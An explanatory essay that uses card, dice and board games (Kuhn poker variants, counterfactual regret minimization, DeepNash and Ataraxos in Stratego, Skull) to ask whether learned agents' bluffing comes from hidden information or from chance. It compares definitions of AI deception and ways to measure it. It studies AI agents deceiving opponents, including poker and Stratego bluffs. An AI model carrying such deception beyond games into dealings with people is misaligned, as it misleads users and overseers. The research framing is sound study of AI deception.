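# Does deception in learned agents come from hidden information or from chance? What games with cards, dice and bluffing can show

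## What do deception, hidden information and chance mean in a game?

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on hands that their opponents cannot see. A player wins the pot, the money staked so far, either by showing the best hand at the end or by betting until everyone else folds (gives up the hand). A bluff is a bet meant to suggest a stronger hand than the player has, and it can work because an opponent may believe it. Park and colleagues' survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes a bluff by Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, which did not have the best cards but bet so much that the other players folded. Poker both hides cards and deals them at random, so a bluff like this one does not show whether the program learned to deceive because of hidden information or because of chance.

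Suppose a player with a weak hand bets ten dollars and the opponent folds. The player may have hoped the opponent would believe the hand was strong. Or the player may have been counting on a lucky card still to come, and would have bet the same amount with both hands face up. In that case the bet was a gamble, meaning a choice with an uncertain payoff whose value does not depend on misleading anyone. The record of the hand looks the same either way. *Poker Arena* (2026), a set of tests that profiles language models as poker players, warns that readers cannot tell strategic deception from accidental aggression with weak cards by looking at a log of actions.

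### The basic terms

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has exact terms for hidden information and chance. A game tree maps every way a game can go. The tree for tic-tac-toe starts with nine branches, one for each square the first player can mark. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. For example, a player who holds a queen may not know whether the opponent has a king or a jack, so those two positions belong to the same information set. A chance move is an event that no player controls, such as the roll of the die in Pig, a game in which players add up their rolls but lose the turn's points if they roll a one. In a zero-sum game, such as poker between two players, whatever one player gains the other loses.

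An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, picking each shape a third of the time. This randomness comes from the players, so it is not a chance move. In self-play, an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. For example, a backgammon program plays both sides of the board, and each side learns from the result.

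*OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software library of games for research on agents that learn from reward, gives a compact notation for most of these ideas. A history $h$ is the sequence of moves so far, and $\tau(h)$ is the player who moves next. Chance is treated as an extra player $c$, so a chance move happens wherever $\tau(h) = c$. The histories that the mover cannot tell apart form a set $s$. A game has perfect information if every such set holds a single history, and imperfect information otherwise. It is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero at every ending.

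Chance is an unusual player in a game. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* that its policy is fixed and publicly known. For example, everyone at the table knows that a fair die shows each face one time in six. Chance also has no payoff, so it gains nothing when a run of lucky rolls leaves a player with a false belief.

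### A private card is a chance move that one player sees

Game theorists treat the random deal and the hidden card in poker as one event, a chance move that only one player observes. The formalism of Lanctot and colleagues allows any move to be private, including a move by chance.

Information sets are easy to count in Kuhn poker, a toy game in which two players each get one card from a three-card deck. With a king, a queen and a jack, there are six equally likely deals. In the private-card version, each player sees only their own card, so the six deals form three information sets of two for the first player to act. In the open-card version, both players see both cards, and the deals form six sets of one. In the blind-card version, neither player looks before betting, and all six deals form a single set. The deck, odds and payoffs are the same in all three versions, which differ only in what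 the players see.

An experimenter can vary whether the game has chance moves and who sees them before acting. At least in poker, these can't be varied independently. Taking the random deal out of Kuhn poker also takes out the private card, unless a player picks the card instead. Hidden information without chance requires a secret that somebody chose. Lanctot and colleagues give an example with rock-paper-scissors, in which one player writes down a shape and lays the paper face down, then the other does the same. The second player has to choose without knowing which of three histories has occurred, even though the game has no chance moves.

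The blind-card version shows why the textbook term "imperfect information" is too broad for studying deception. The first player cannot tell six deals apart, so the information is imperfect. But hidden information, in the sense that matters for deception, is a fact that one player knows and another doesn't, and here neither player knows anything the other doesn't. Dealing the blind cards after the betting would not change anyone's decision, so for the players the deal is equivalent to a die roll after the betting.

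Kovařík and colleagues raise a related problem with classical game trees, which group the positions that look alike to the player about to move but do not record what the other players have seen in the meantime or when they saw it. They propose a model that records private and public observations separately. This matters for the study of bluffing because a bettor has to know what the opponent has not seen.

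Some ways of classifying uncertainty do not separate chance from hidden information. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) groups dice rolls and card draws together as irreducible randomness. That is fair as far as the odds go, but both players see a backgammon roll, while only one sees a card dealt privately in poker.

### Four kinds of game

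Crossing the two factors gives four groups of familiar games.

| | No hidden information | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|
| **No chance moves** | Tic-tac-toe, chess, Go | Stratego, phantom tic-tac-toe |
| **Chance moves** | Backgammon, Pig | Poker, Liar's Dice |

Most of the table follows Lanctot and colleagues, who separate perfect-information games with chance events from those without. They keep imperfect-information games in one class, which includes games both with and without chance. In Liar's Dice, players roll dice, look at them in secret and make claims about what everyone has rolled, so the game has a chance move whose result is hidden. Phantom tic-tac-toe has no dice or cards, but the players cannot see each other's marks. Stratego also has no chance moves, and each player arranges an army of pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free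 Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) nonetheless reports bluffs by its trained agent, DeepNash, which chased an enemy piece with a low-ranking piece as if the chasing piece were the strongest on the board.

If an agent trained on Stratego deceived more than one trained on backgammon, that would be weak evidence that hidden information caused the difference. The two games also differ in length, difficulty, number of pieces and what makes a good move, and any of these could change what an agent learns. For language models, the vocabulary used to describe each game matters too. Writing about poker often uses the word "bluff" and advises players when to do it, while writing about Pig is mostly about when to stop rolling. A model that deceives more in poker may be repeating what people write about poker.

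Critics of research into strategic deception say that much of it relies on anecdotes, very specific situations or experiments without control conditions. Taylor and Bergen (2025) draw on this criticism in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* and address it with minimal pairs, which are two situations that differ in one small but strategically important way. Tic-tac-toe and its phantom version are fairly close to a minimal pair, although hiding the marks also makes the game harder. The three versions of Kuhn poker fit the definition more closely.

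### Three definitions applied to one bet

To compare definitions it helps to put numbers on the weak-hand bet. Say that the player has a strong hand half the time, always bets a strong hand, and bets one weak hand in three. The opponent knows these habits. Before any bet, the opponent gives a strong hand a probability of 1/2. Strong hands then account for 1/2 of all deals and weak-hand bets for another 1/6, so after a bet the probability of a strong hand is

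$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/6} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

On this occasion the hand is weak, and the opponent, who holds something middling that would have won, folds.

A functional definition of deception depends on what the signal does and who benefits. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's well-known version, as summarised in a forum comment on “Deception as Cooperation”, a signal is deceptive if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state or raises it for a false one, and the sender benefits. The bet meets this definition because it raised the opponent's estimate of a strong hand from 1/2 to 3/4 while the hand was weak, and the bettor took the pot. Taylor and Bergen use a similar account, adapted from research on animals, in which a receiver registers a signal and responds as suits its usual meaning, the meaning is untrue in this case, and the sender benefits from the response. They leave intention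 out because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as Park's, also defines deception by its causal effects and compares this definition with accounts that require a false statement or an intention.

The functional approach also has trouble with cases that look innocent. Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, argues that some perfectly cooperative exchanges, in which nobody exploits anybody, create a problem for functional theories, particularly Skyrms's. Accidents are also difficult to classify. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it. This looks like deceit,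 but the machine's silence was not produced because of its effect on anyone.

The intentional definition closes that gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional version, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli turned this into a definition that researchers can check in a game, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not believe it. Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour alone. T believes the proposition if T acts as though T had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently on observing it to be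 false. S intends an outcome if S would be content to switch to an alternative policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

The bet meets each condition. The opponent folded, as they would have if they had seen strong cards. If they had seen weak cards, they would have called (matched the bet to see the hands), so they held a false belief. The bettor had looked at the cards and did not share that belief. The bettor also intended the fold, because they would have had no reason to bet the weak hand if they were certain to win the pot anyway. A gambler who made the same bet expecting a call and hoping for a lucky card would not meet this last condition.

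The functional and intentional definitions, then, agree on a poker bet, but they disagree on the example that Sahbane and colleagues use to explain theirs. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and can defend or retreat. A target watches, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. A weak signaller prefers to retreat but cares more about avoiding an attack. It earns 1 for retreating and 2 for escaping attack, so it would rather defend and not be attacked (2) than retreat and be attacked (1). In equilibrium the signaller defends whatever its type, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Sahbane and colleagues classify a weak signaller's defence as deception. But since both types defend, the target's probability of facing a strong opponent stays at 0.9 after it sees the defence, so by Skyrms's test the defence is not misleading. Whether an experimenter records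 a deception here therefore depends on which definition they use.

Broader definitions also include concealment. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) uses one from the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who hold that people distort perceived reality either by "showing the false" or by "hiding the true". The broadest definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cover keeping someone from acquiring a true belief, and even letting a false belief stand. Under these definitions, the weak-hand bet is still deception, but so is holding one's cards face down, which every poker player does in every hand. A measure based on them would count every hand of the private-card version as deceptive before anyone had made a bet.

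The encyclopedia also gives the standard objection that being ignorant of something is different from being wrong about it. Someone who does not know the capital of Estonia is in a different state from someone who thinks it is Riga. This objection seems right for face-down cards, which leave an opponent guessing. But Krstić argues that deception can happen with no signal at all, and prefers to count a state as deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead. For example, a player with a very strong hand might decline to bet so that the opponent thinks the hand is weak and bets. This still looks like deception, even though the player has told nobody anything.

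For trained agents, a workable definition keeps the core of the functional one and adds a reason. Deception is an act or message that tends to give another agent a false belief, made because that effect benefits the agent responsible. Requiring this reason excludes the coin-flipping machine, while the words "tends to" leave room for a bluff that an opponent calls. In ordinary English, as the encyclopedia notes, "deceive" implies success, so a player whose bluff fails has deceived nobody. But an experimenter who wants to know what an agent has learned should count the attempt.

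### Is a bluff deception if the rules allow it?

Everyone at a poker table knows that the others may misrepresent their hands, so some people conclude that a bluff is no more deceptive than taking a bishop in chess.

Much of the writing on bluffs treats them as deception even when the game permits them. *The Moral Poker Face*, a philosophical article on when bluffing is permissible, calls it a type of deception and accepts that poker permits and sometimes requires it. Lee, in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, quotes Carr's well-known defence of business bluffing, which describes "cunning deception" as vital in poker and adds that nobody thinks the worse of the game for it. On this view, permission determines whether a bluff is wrong, but not how it affects the opponent's beliefs. Researchers on language models often label moves the same way. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses the card game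 Bluff, in which players lay cards face down and claim a rank for them. It labels a move deceptive if and only if at least one card does not match the claim, even though the rules allow false claims.

The best-developed argument from consent concerns lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hugo Grotius's view that one cannot lie to a person who has expressly agreed to hear untruths. It also discusses Thomas Carson's case of two cynical negotiators who both misstate their limits and both know it. On Carson's account, neither is lying, because neither vouches for the truth of what they say. A bet is not a statement, but the encyclopedia's definitions of deception don't require one. Someone who packs a bag to make a thief think the house will soon be empty deceives the thief without saying anything. A bluff can therefore count as deception even if it is not a lie.

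A better objection is that the opponent in the example above made no obvious mistake. The opponent knew how often the player bluffs and, on seeing the bet, correctly put the chance of a strong hand at 3/4. However, the opponent misjudged this particular bet and folded a winning hand because of it. Whether this counts as deception depends on whether one is judging the player's habit or the single bet.

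*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025), a study of two learning methods in a small poker game, gives another version of this doubt, describing programs' bluffs as a by-product of optimal play rather than psychological manipulation. That may well be true of what goes on inside the programs. But their bluffing still meets the definition above, because it earns money only when opponents respond to strength that is not there. Shkolnikov, who is generally sceptical of claims about deceptive machines, accepts poker as a useful baseline because misrepresenting a hand can raise expected winnings. He does not accept that such behaviour shows a deceptive aim that the system came up with on its own.

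Permission to bluff matters most when researchers generalise from the game. *The Moral Poker Face* rejects an attempt to justify everyday bluffing by analogy with games, partly because people in everyday life, unlike poker players, don't know that bluffing is part of what is going on. A program that bluffs at poker differs in the same way from a program that would mislead someone who had no reason to expect it.

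## Why does hiding a card make bluffing pay?

Kuhn poker is small enough to solve by hand, so it shows exactly what a hidden card adds to a game. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to a three-card deck and worked out every equilibrium of the resulting game.

Each player puts an ante of one chip into the pot and gets one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player either checks, which means declining to bet, or bets one more chip. After a check, the second player can also check, which ends the betting, or bet. A player who faces a bet either calls by adding a chip or folds and loses the ante. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The loser therefore loses one chip, or two if someone called a bet.

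### How often should a player bet a jack?

A player who faces a bet should call with a king, which cannot lose, and fold a jack, which cannot win. The queen is harder to play because it beats a jack but loses to a king.

Say the second player holds a queen and the first player bets. Folding costs 1. Calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. The first player is as likely to hold one as the other, so if they bet jacks with probability $j$ and kings with probability $k$, the chance that a given bet comes from a jack is $j/(j+k)$. Calling and folding are worth the same when

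$$2\cdot\frac{j}{j+k}-2\cdot\frac{k}{j+k}=-1,$$

which gives $k=3j$. The first player should bet jacks one third as often as kings. A bet then comes from a king three times in four, which is the same proportion as in the earlier example of the weak-hand bet.

If the first player bluffed more than this, the second player would call with every queen, and every bluff would lose. If the first player bet kings but bluffed less, the second player would fold every queen, and the first player could gain by bluffing more.

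Similar reasoning shows how often the second player should call with a queen. A first player who checks a jack loses 1. If they bet it, half the time they run into a king and lose 2. The other half of the time the second player has a queen and calls with some probability $c$. The bet is worth

$$\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac12\big[(1-c)\cdot 1+c\cdot(-2)\big]=-\tfrac12-\tfrac32c,$$

which equals $-1$, the value of checking, when $c=1/3$.

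The full solution has one free number, $\alpha$, the probability that the first player bets a jack. It can take any value from 0 to 1/3.

| | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player, to start** | bet with probability $\alpha$ | check | bet with probability $3\alpha$ |
| **First player, facing a bet after checking** | fold | call with probability $\alpha+1/3$ | call |
| **Second player, after a check** | bet with probability 1/3 | check | bet |
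| **Second player, facing a bet** | fold | call with probability 1/3 | call |

When both players follow the table, the first player on average loses 1 chip with a jack, loses 1/3 of a chip with a queen and wins 7/6 chips with a king. These average $-1/18$, so the first player loses about 5.6 chips per hundred hands. Kuhn thought this was probably because the first player has to take the initiative.

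*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) points out that at least one player randomises in every equilibrium of Kuhn poker, and that these equilibria contain elements of deception.

### Two reasons to bluff

In equilibrium, a player with a jack loses one chip on average whether they bet or check, but a player who never bluffs with a jack does worse once the opponent adapts. Suppose the second player never bets a jack but otherwise follows the table. The first player can then fold every queen to a bet, since every bet comes from a king, and bet every king, which raises their average result from $-1/18$ to $+1/18$. Bluffing with every jack is even worse for the second player, because the first player can call with every queen, check every king to collect from the bluffs, and win 1/6 of a chip per hand. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* makes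 the general point that opponents can exploit a player who bets only strong hands.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave two motives for bluffing. Guazzini and Vilone (2009), in *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games*, quote the first as the desire to give "a (false) impression of strength in (real) weakness". This is the familiar motive, as when a player bets with a jack to make an opponent fold a queen. The second is to give a false impression of weakness when one is strong. An opponent who knows that some bets are bluffs will sometimes call with a queen when the bettor has a king. A bluff that gets caught can still be useful, because it keeps the opponent calling in later hands.

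A player can also hide strength more directly, by checking a king and hoping the opponent bets. Kuhn calls this underbidding. In his solution, the first player both bluffs and underbids unless $\alpha$ is at one end of its range. When $\alpha$ is 0, they check every king and never bluff, and when it is 1/3, they bet every king.

In von Neumann's poker model, each player's hand is a private random number between 0 and 1, and only the first player can bet. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, solve it with the same kind of indifference argument. If the bet equals the pot, the first player bets the best 2/9 of hands and the worst 1/9, and checks the rest. The first player bluffs with the worst hands because a bluff that gets called will probably lose whatever the hand, while a middling hand can still win if the player checks it. This is also why the first player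 in Kuhn poker bluffs with jacks and never with queens.

Whether a bluffer needs to randomise depends on details of the game. In von Neumann's model, the bluffer bets every hand below 1/9 without randomising, and the opponent cannot predict the bluffs because they cannot see the hand. Kuhn poker has only three cards, so the player has to add some randomness. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* shows that von Neumann's equilibrium disappears if the first player can choose among many bet sizes, and offers a solution in which the player randomises with weak hands.

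### Which bluffing rate can serve as a benchmark?

In Kuhn poker, there is no single correct bluffing rate for the first player, so a researcher who trains an agent to play that role can't compare its bluffing rate with a single correct value.

The first player can bet kings as often as they like, provided they bet jacks a third as often, because a king earns them 7/6 on average whether they bet or check. If they bet, an opponent with a jack folds, so they win 1, and an opponent with a queen calls a third of the time, so they win 4/3 on average. If they check, an opponent with a jack bluffs a third of the time, so they win 4/3 on average, and an opponent with a queen checks, so they win 1. An agent may therefore be playing perfectly as first player whether it never bluffs or bluffs with a third of its jacks.

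The second player doesn't have this freedom. After a check, they should always bet a king, because it can't lose and the bet sometimes gets a call. A first player with a queen must then choose, as before, between folding, which loses 1, and calling, which wins or loses 2, so the second player must bet jacks exactly 1/3 of the time. A rate of 10% would be fine for the first player but a mistake for the second. Averaging an agent's bluffing rates across the two positions would hide this difference.

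Researchers who need a reference player must choose a value of $\alpha$. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on poker agents that learn to take advantage of weak opponents, uses 1/3, the top of the range. Compared with that player, an agent that bluffs less often when it moves first might seem too honest, even though its strategy is equally sound.

Changing the stakes would remove the ambiguity. Kuhn also solved the game for an ante of $a$ and a bet of $b$. When the bet is smaller than the ante, each player has a single correct bluffing rate, $b/(2a+b)$. With an ante of two chips and a bet of one, each should bluff with one jack in five. When the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice as large, the first player never bluffs and the second still does. The original game has so many solutions because its ante and bet are equal, which puts it on the boundary between these cases.

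### The same cards, face up or unseen

The open-card and blind-card versions have simpler solutions. In the open-card version, if a player bets a jack, the opponent can see that it is the lower card and will call, so the player loses two chips instead of one. A sound player never bets the lower card, so the player with the higher card wins one chip. Each player has the higher card in three of the six deals, so the value of the game is 0.

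In the blind-card version, nobody looks at a card until the betting is over. Calling a bet wins 2 or loses 2 with equal probability, so it is worth 0 on average, while folding loses 1. A sound opponent therefore always calls, so a bet only raises the stakes and the game's value is again 0.

| | Private cards | Open cards | Blind cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of betting a jack** | $-1$ | $-2$ | 0, averaged over all unseen cards |
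| **Value of checking it** | $-1$ | $-1$ | 0, averaged over all unseen cards |
| **How often a sound player bets jacks** | 0 to 1/3 as first player, 1/3 as second after a check | never | any rate |
| **Value of the game to the first player** | $-1/18$ | 0 | 0 |

The "any rate" in the blind-card column can mislead anyone counting bluffs. A player who bets every hand without looking also bets every jack, so in a log of cards and actions they would appear to bluff three times as often as an equilibrium player with private cards, even though they never knew their card was weak.

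Hiding the card makes bluffing worthwhile because it gives a sensible opponent a reason to fold the better hand. In both the private and open versions, a bet with a losing card gains 2 chips if the opponent folds, because the bettor wins 1 instead of losing 1, and loses 1 extra chip if the opponent calls. The bet therefore breaks even when the opponent folds one time in three. With open cards, a sensible opponent never folds a winning card. With private cards, an opponent with a queen folds two times in three and an opponent with a king never folds. When the bettor has a jack, the opponent is equally likely to hold either card, so the opponent folds exactly one time in three and the bet breaks even.

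Hiding only the bettor's card is enough to make bluffing profitable. If the second player's queen is face up and the first player's card is hidden, the second player cannot tell whether the first has a jack or a king, so the first player can bet with every king and one jack in three. If instead the first player's jack is face up and the second player's card is hidden, the second player knows that either remaining card beats a jack, and always calls.

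But a hidden card does not guarantee bluffing. When a player holds the jack, the opponent holds the king half the time and never folds it, so a bluff can succeed at most half the time. For a bet of $b$ and an ante of $a$, a bluff breaks even only if the opponent folds with probability $b/(2a+b)$. That probability exceeds one half when the bet is more than twice the ante. Kuhn's solution for such large bets contains no bluffing, although the cards are still private.

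### What if the opponent folds when they should not?

So far the opponents have played well, but real opponents make mistakes, and half-trained programs make many. Suppose the opponent folds with probability $f$ regardless of their cards.

In the blind-card version, a bet wins 1 when the opponent folds and is worth 0 on average when they call. It therefore gains $f$, compared with 0 for checking against an opponent who checks in return. Any amount of wrongful folding makes it profitable. With open cards, a bet on the losing card is worth

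$$f\cdot 1+(1-f)\cdot(-2)=3f-2,$$

which beats the $-1$ from checking once $f$ exceeds 1/3. An opponent who folds one time in ten gives the blind bettor a tenth of a chip per bet, but the open-card bettor would still do 0.7 of a chip worse than by checking. Against an opponent who folds half the time, betting pays in both versions.

Neither bet misrepresents something that the bettor knows and the opponent doesn't. With open cards, the opponent can see that they are winning and folds anyway. With blind cards, they might fold because they take the bet as a sign of strength, forgetting that nobody has looked. An agent could keep betting against such an opponent after learning only that betting makes money. So profit from betting weak cards is weak evidence that an agent has learned to deceive, unless its opponents are good enough to call when they should.

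### Adding chance while the cards stay hidden

The three versions change what the players see. *Von Neumann and Newman poker with a flip of hand values*, by Bernasconi, Lorenz and Spöhel, instead adds chance to a game whose hands stay private. It uses von Neumann's model with a bet the size of the pot, but whenever the players compare hands, a biased coin toss decides whether the higher or lower hand wins. The lower hand wins with probability $q$, which both players know. The coin represents the shared cards dealt late in many forms of poker, which can turn a weak hand into a strong one.

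More chance leads to less bluffing. By their formulas, bluffs make up a third of the first player's bets when $q$ is 0, a quarter when $q$ is 1/6, and none once $q$ passes 1/3. Beyond that point, even the worst hand wins often enough to be worth a call, so the second player calls every bet. Bluffing can't work against an opponent who never folds, so the first player just bets the better half of their hands. At $q=1/2$, the players can't learn anything from their hands about who will win, so the game is much like blind-card poker.

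The same coin would have a similar effect in Kuhn poker. A player with a losing card who calls a bet from a player with a king wins 2 with probability $q$ and loses 2 otherwise, for an average of $4q-2$. Folding loses 1, so calling is better once $q$ is more than 1/4, and bluffing stops.

Adding chance at first raises the first player's expected share of the pot, from 5/9 with no coin to 7/12 when $q$ is 1/3. The coin makes the opponent call more often, so the first player wins more with strong hands. An experimenter who used winnings to measure bluffing success would wrongly conclude that the coin increased it.

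These results are about ideal players and did not come from training an agent. They count against the idea that chance alone makes bluffing profitable, but they can't completely separate chance from hidden information, because the private hands are still dealt at random.

### How a program learns to bluff without instructions

Some poker programs bluff because their designers programmed them to. *Bayesian Poker* (2013) describes one that bluffs 5% of the time in the last round of betting, a figure its designers set by hand. The program also varies its play in close decisions, which by itself produces some apparent bluffing.

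Programs may also learn to bluff from wins and losses alone. Guazzini and Vilone simulated four players with a simple learning rule. Each player had a table of probabilities for folding, calling and raising, all starting at 1/3, for different hand strengths and pot sizes. Winning made a player more likely to repeat its last action in the same situation, and losing made it less likely. Over 20 games of 2,000 hands, the players came to raise more with strong hands, and more when the pot was small. Their raising probabilities also had irregular bumps, which Guazzini and Vilone interpret as bluffs. This is weak evidence, because a player that learns from one random hand at a time would probably have some bumps in its table even if it had never seen its cards.

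Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard way of solving poker games by self-play, has firmer theory behind it. Regret here means how much better an action would have done than the player's current strategy. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) sets out the steps. In each round, the program calculates the regret for every action at every information set and adds it to a running total. Writing $R(a)$ for the total for action $a$, it then plays that action in the next round with probability

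$$\frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b),0)}.$$

Actions with negative totals get no probability, unless every total is zero or below, in which case the program can play anything. At the end, the program outputs the average of its strategies over all rounds. These steps include no rule about bluffing or the opponent's beliefs.

The first few rounds of Kuhn poker can be worked out by hand if both players start by choosing at random and update together. For a first player with a jack, betting is worth $-1/2$, because a random opponent folds half the time. Checking is worth $-5/4$, because the player sometimes calls a later bet by mistake. An equal mix of the two, which is the current strategy, is worth $-7/8$. Betting therefore has a regret of $+3/8$ and checking has a regret of $-3/8$, so the player bets every jack in round two.

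By then the opponent has learned to call with queens and kings. Betting a jack now loses 2 chips and checking loses 1, so checking gains 1 chip of regret. The regret totals become 3/8 for betting and 5/8 for checking, so in round three the player bets jacks 3/8 of the time. The opponent is still calling, so by round four the player has stopped bluffing.

The same calculation for the other two versions gives the following rates of betting a jack.

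| Round | Private cards | Open cards | Blind cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **3** | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Long-run average** | between 0 and 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

For the first four rounds, the learners with private and open cards behave identically. Both start by betting losing cards because their untrained opponents fold too often, and both stop when the opponents learn to call. Only the learner with private cards starts again, because an opponent who calls with every queen loses to kings and eventually learns to fold some queens, which makes betting a jack profitable. An experimenter who stopped training early could find the same amount of "bluffing" in both versions and conclude that hidden information made no difference.

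The blind-card learner bets every hand because its opponent folds half the time at first, which makes betting look good. Once the opponent learns to call every bet, betting and checking are both worth 0, so the learner builds up no new regret and never stops betting.

According to *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), CFR converges to an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. With private cards, the second player's rate of betting jacks after a check must therefore approach 1/3. This guarantee applies only to the average strategy. In most versions of CFR, according to *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019), the strategy of the latest round does not converge, so a researcher who measures bluffing in that round may find a rate above or below 1/3, depending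 on when they measure.

Even the average strategy doesn't determine a single bluffing rate for the first player. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ran CFR and two related methods on Kuhn poker and describes the average strategy moving along the family of equilibria as training continues. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018) found something similar in von Neumann's model, where the simplest form of CFR settles on one of many equilibria more or less at random. Two training runs could therefore end with quite different first-player bluffing rates even if neither agent had learned the game better or become more deceptive than the other.

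## Can an agent deceive in a game without dice or dealt cards?

Yes, a player can bluff about a secret they chose themselves, and a small change to the weak-hand bet shows how. The first player secretly picks a hand instead of being dealt one. A weak hand is free, but a player who picks a strong hand must pay the opponent two chips when the game ends. The opponent always has a middling hand, which beats the weak one and loses to the strong one. Each player antes one chip, and the first player can check or bet one more.

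If the first player always bought the strong hand and bet, the opponent would always fold, and the first player would win one chip after paying two, a net loss of one. The first player does better by sometimes bluffing with the weak hand. As in Kuhn poker, when one bet in four is a bluff, the opponent gains nothing by switching between calling and folding. If the opponent calls half the time, a strong bet earns $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(2)-2=-\tfrac12$ and a weak bet earns $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-2)=-\tfrac12$, so the first player loses half a chip per game instead of one. The loss would return to one chip if the opponent could see which hand was chosen, so the improvement comes entirely from hiding the choice.

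Both players randomise here but, as in rock-paper-scissors, their randomising is not a chance move. The bluff meets the intentional definition of deception but fails Skyrms's test, because this player always bets, so the bet does not change the opponent's estimate.

Without the fee, everyone would pick the strong hand and nobody could bluff. Stratego avoids this problem by giving both sides identical armies, so putting a strong piece in one place leaves a weaker piece for somewhere else.

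### Secret armies in Stratego

Each Stratego player has 40 pieces, whose identities are hidden from the opponent, and tries to capture the enemy flag. When one piece moves onto another, both players see the two pieces' identities, and the lower-ranked piece comes off the board. The 10 is the strongest piece, but the Spy, which loses to almost everything, captures the 10 if the Spy attacks first.

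DeepNash learned through self-play both to arrange its pieces and to move them, without an explicit model of what its opponent knows. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on Gravon, an online games site. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes three bluffs from these matches. In the chase mentioned earlier, DeepNash pursued an 8 with a Scout, which has a rank of only 2. The opponent apparently mistook the Scout for the 10, led it towards a Spy, attacked with the Spy and lost it. In another match DeepNash advanced its real 10, and the opponent, apparently suspecting a bluff, attacked with an 8 and lost it. In the third, DeepNash moved a Scout up to the enemy 10 as if it were a Spy, which helped DeepNash capture a 5 elsewhere.

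The Scout's chase is the most convincing of these examples. An 8 captures a Scout, so the chase would have been a blunder against an opponent who knew the piece's rank. The advance of the 10 is weaker evidence, since moving a strong piece forward is often a good idea and the opponent may have misread an ordinary move. The DeepNash team picked these examples by hand and did not report how often the agent bluffed. Stratego games often run to hundreds of moves, so 50 matches would probably contain a few that looked like clever bluffs whatever the agent had learned. The team also cautions that it uses words like "deception" because a human observer might naturally describe the play that way.

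DeepNash also seems to favor keeping its pieces' identities hidden. In one position it could have taken a 6 with its 9 but gave that move no probability, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. In another it had lost a 7 and an 8, yet it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. Many of the opponent's strong pieces had been revealed, but almost none of DeepNash's had. The working definition of deception excludes this kind of concealment.

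Ataraxos, a later Stratego agent, plays much better. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report that it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. One network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Ataraxos also beat top players at Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side that they say rewards more bluffing. But their main results are wins and losses, which don't measure how often an agent bluffs.

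Ataraxos's belief network, which guesses the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see, could help a researcher find out. If the researcher ran it from the opponent's side, it would show whether each of Ataraxos's moves made the guess about Ataraxos's pieces better or worse. The network learned from Ataraxos's own games, so it represents an observer who is used to the agent's bluffs, and a human opponent might believe something else. A well-calibrated observer's guesses improve on average as it sees more moves, but it will still be badly wrong about some of them. Counting the misleading moves would therefore reveal more than averaging over all moves.

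### Forcing and forbidding bluffs in Skull

In Skull, each player has three rose cards and one skull, and lays some face down in a stack. The players then bid on how many cards they could turn over without finding a skull. The highest bidder must then turn over that many, starting with their own stack. A player with a skull on top can still bid, hoping that an opponent will bid higher and turn over the skull.

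In the bachelor's thesis *Skull and Roses*, Ditu simulated this game between two agents that learned to bid by trial and error. Some agents were free to bid as they liked, while others had to bluff at a set rate or were not supposed to bluff at all. Each pairing played 100 runs of 1,000 rounds.

| Pairing | Average wins, first agent | Average wins, second agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Free against forced to bluff** | 494.78 | 505.22 |
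| **Free against forbidden to bluff** | 499.92 | 500.08 |
| **Both forbidden to bluff** | 499.87 | 500.13 |

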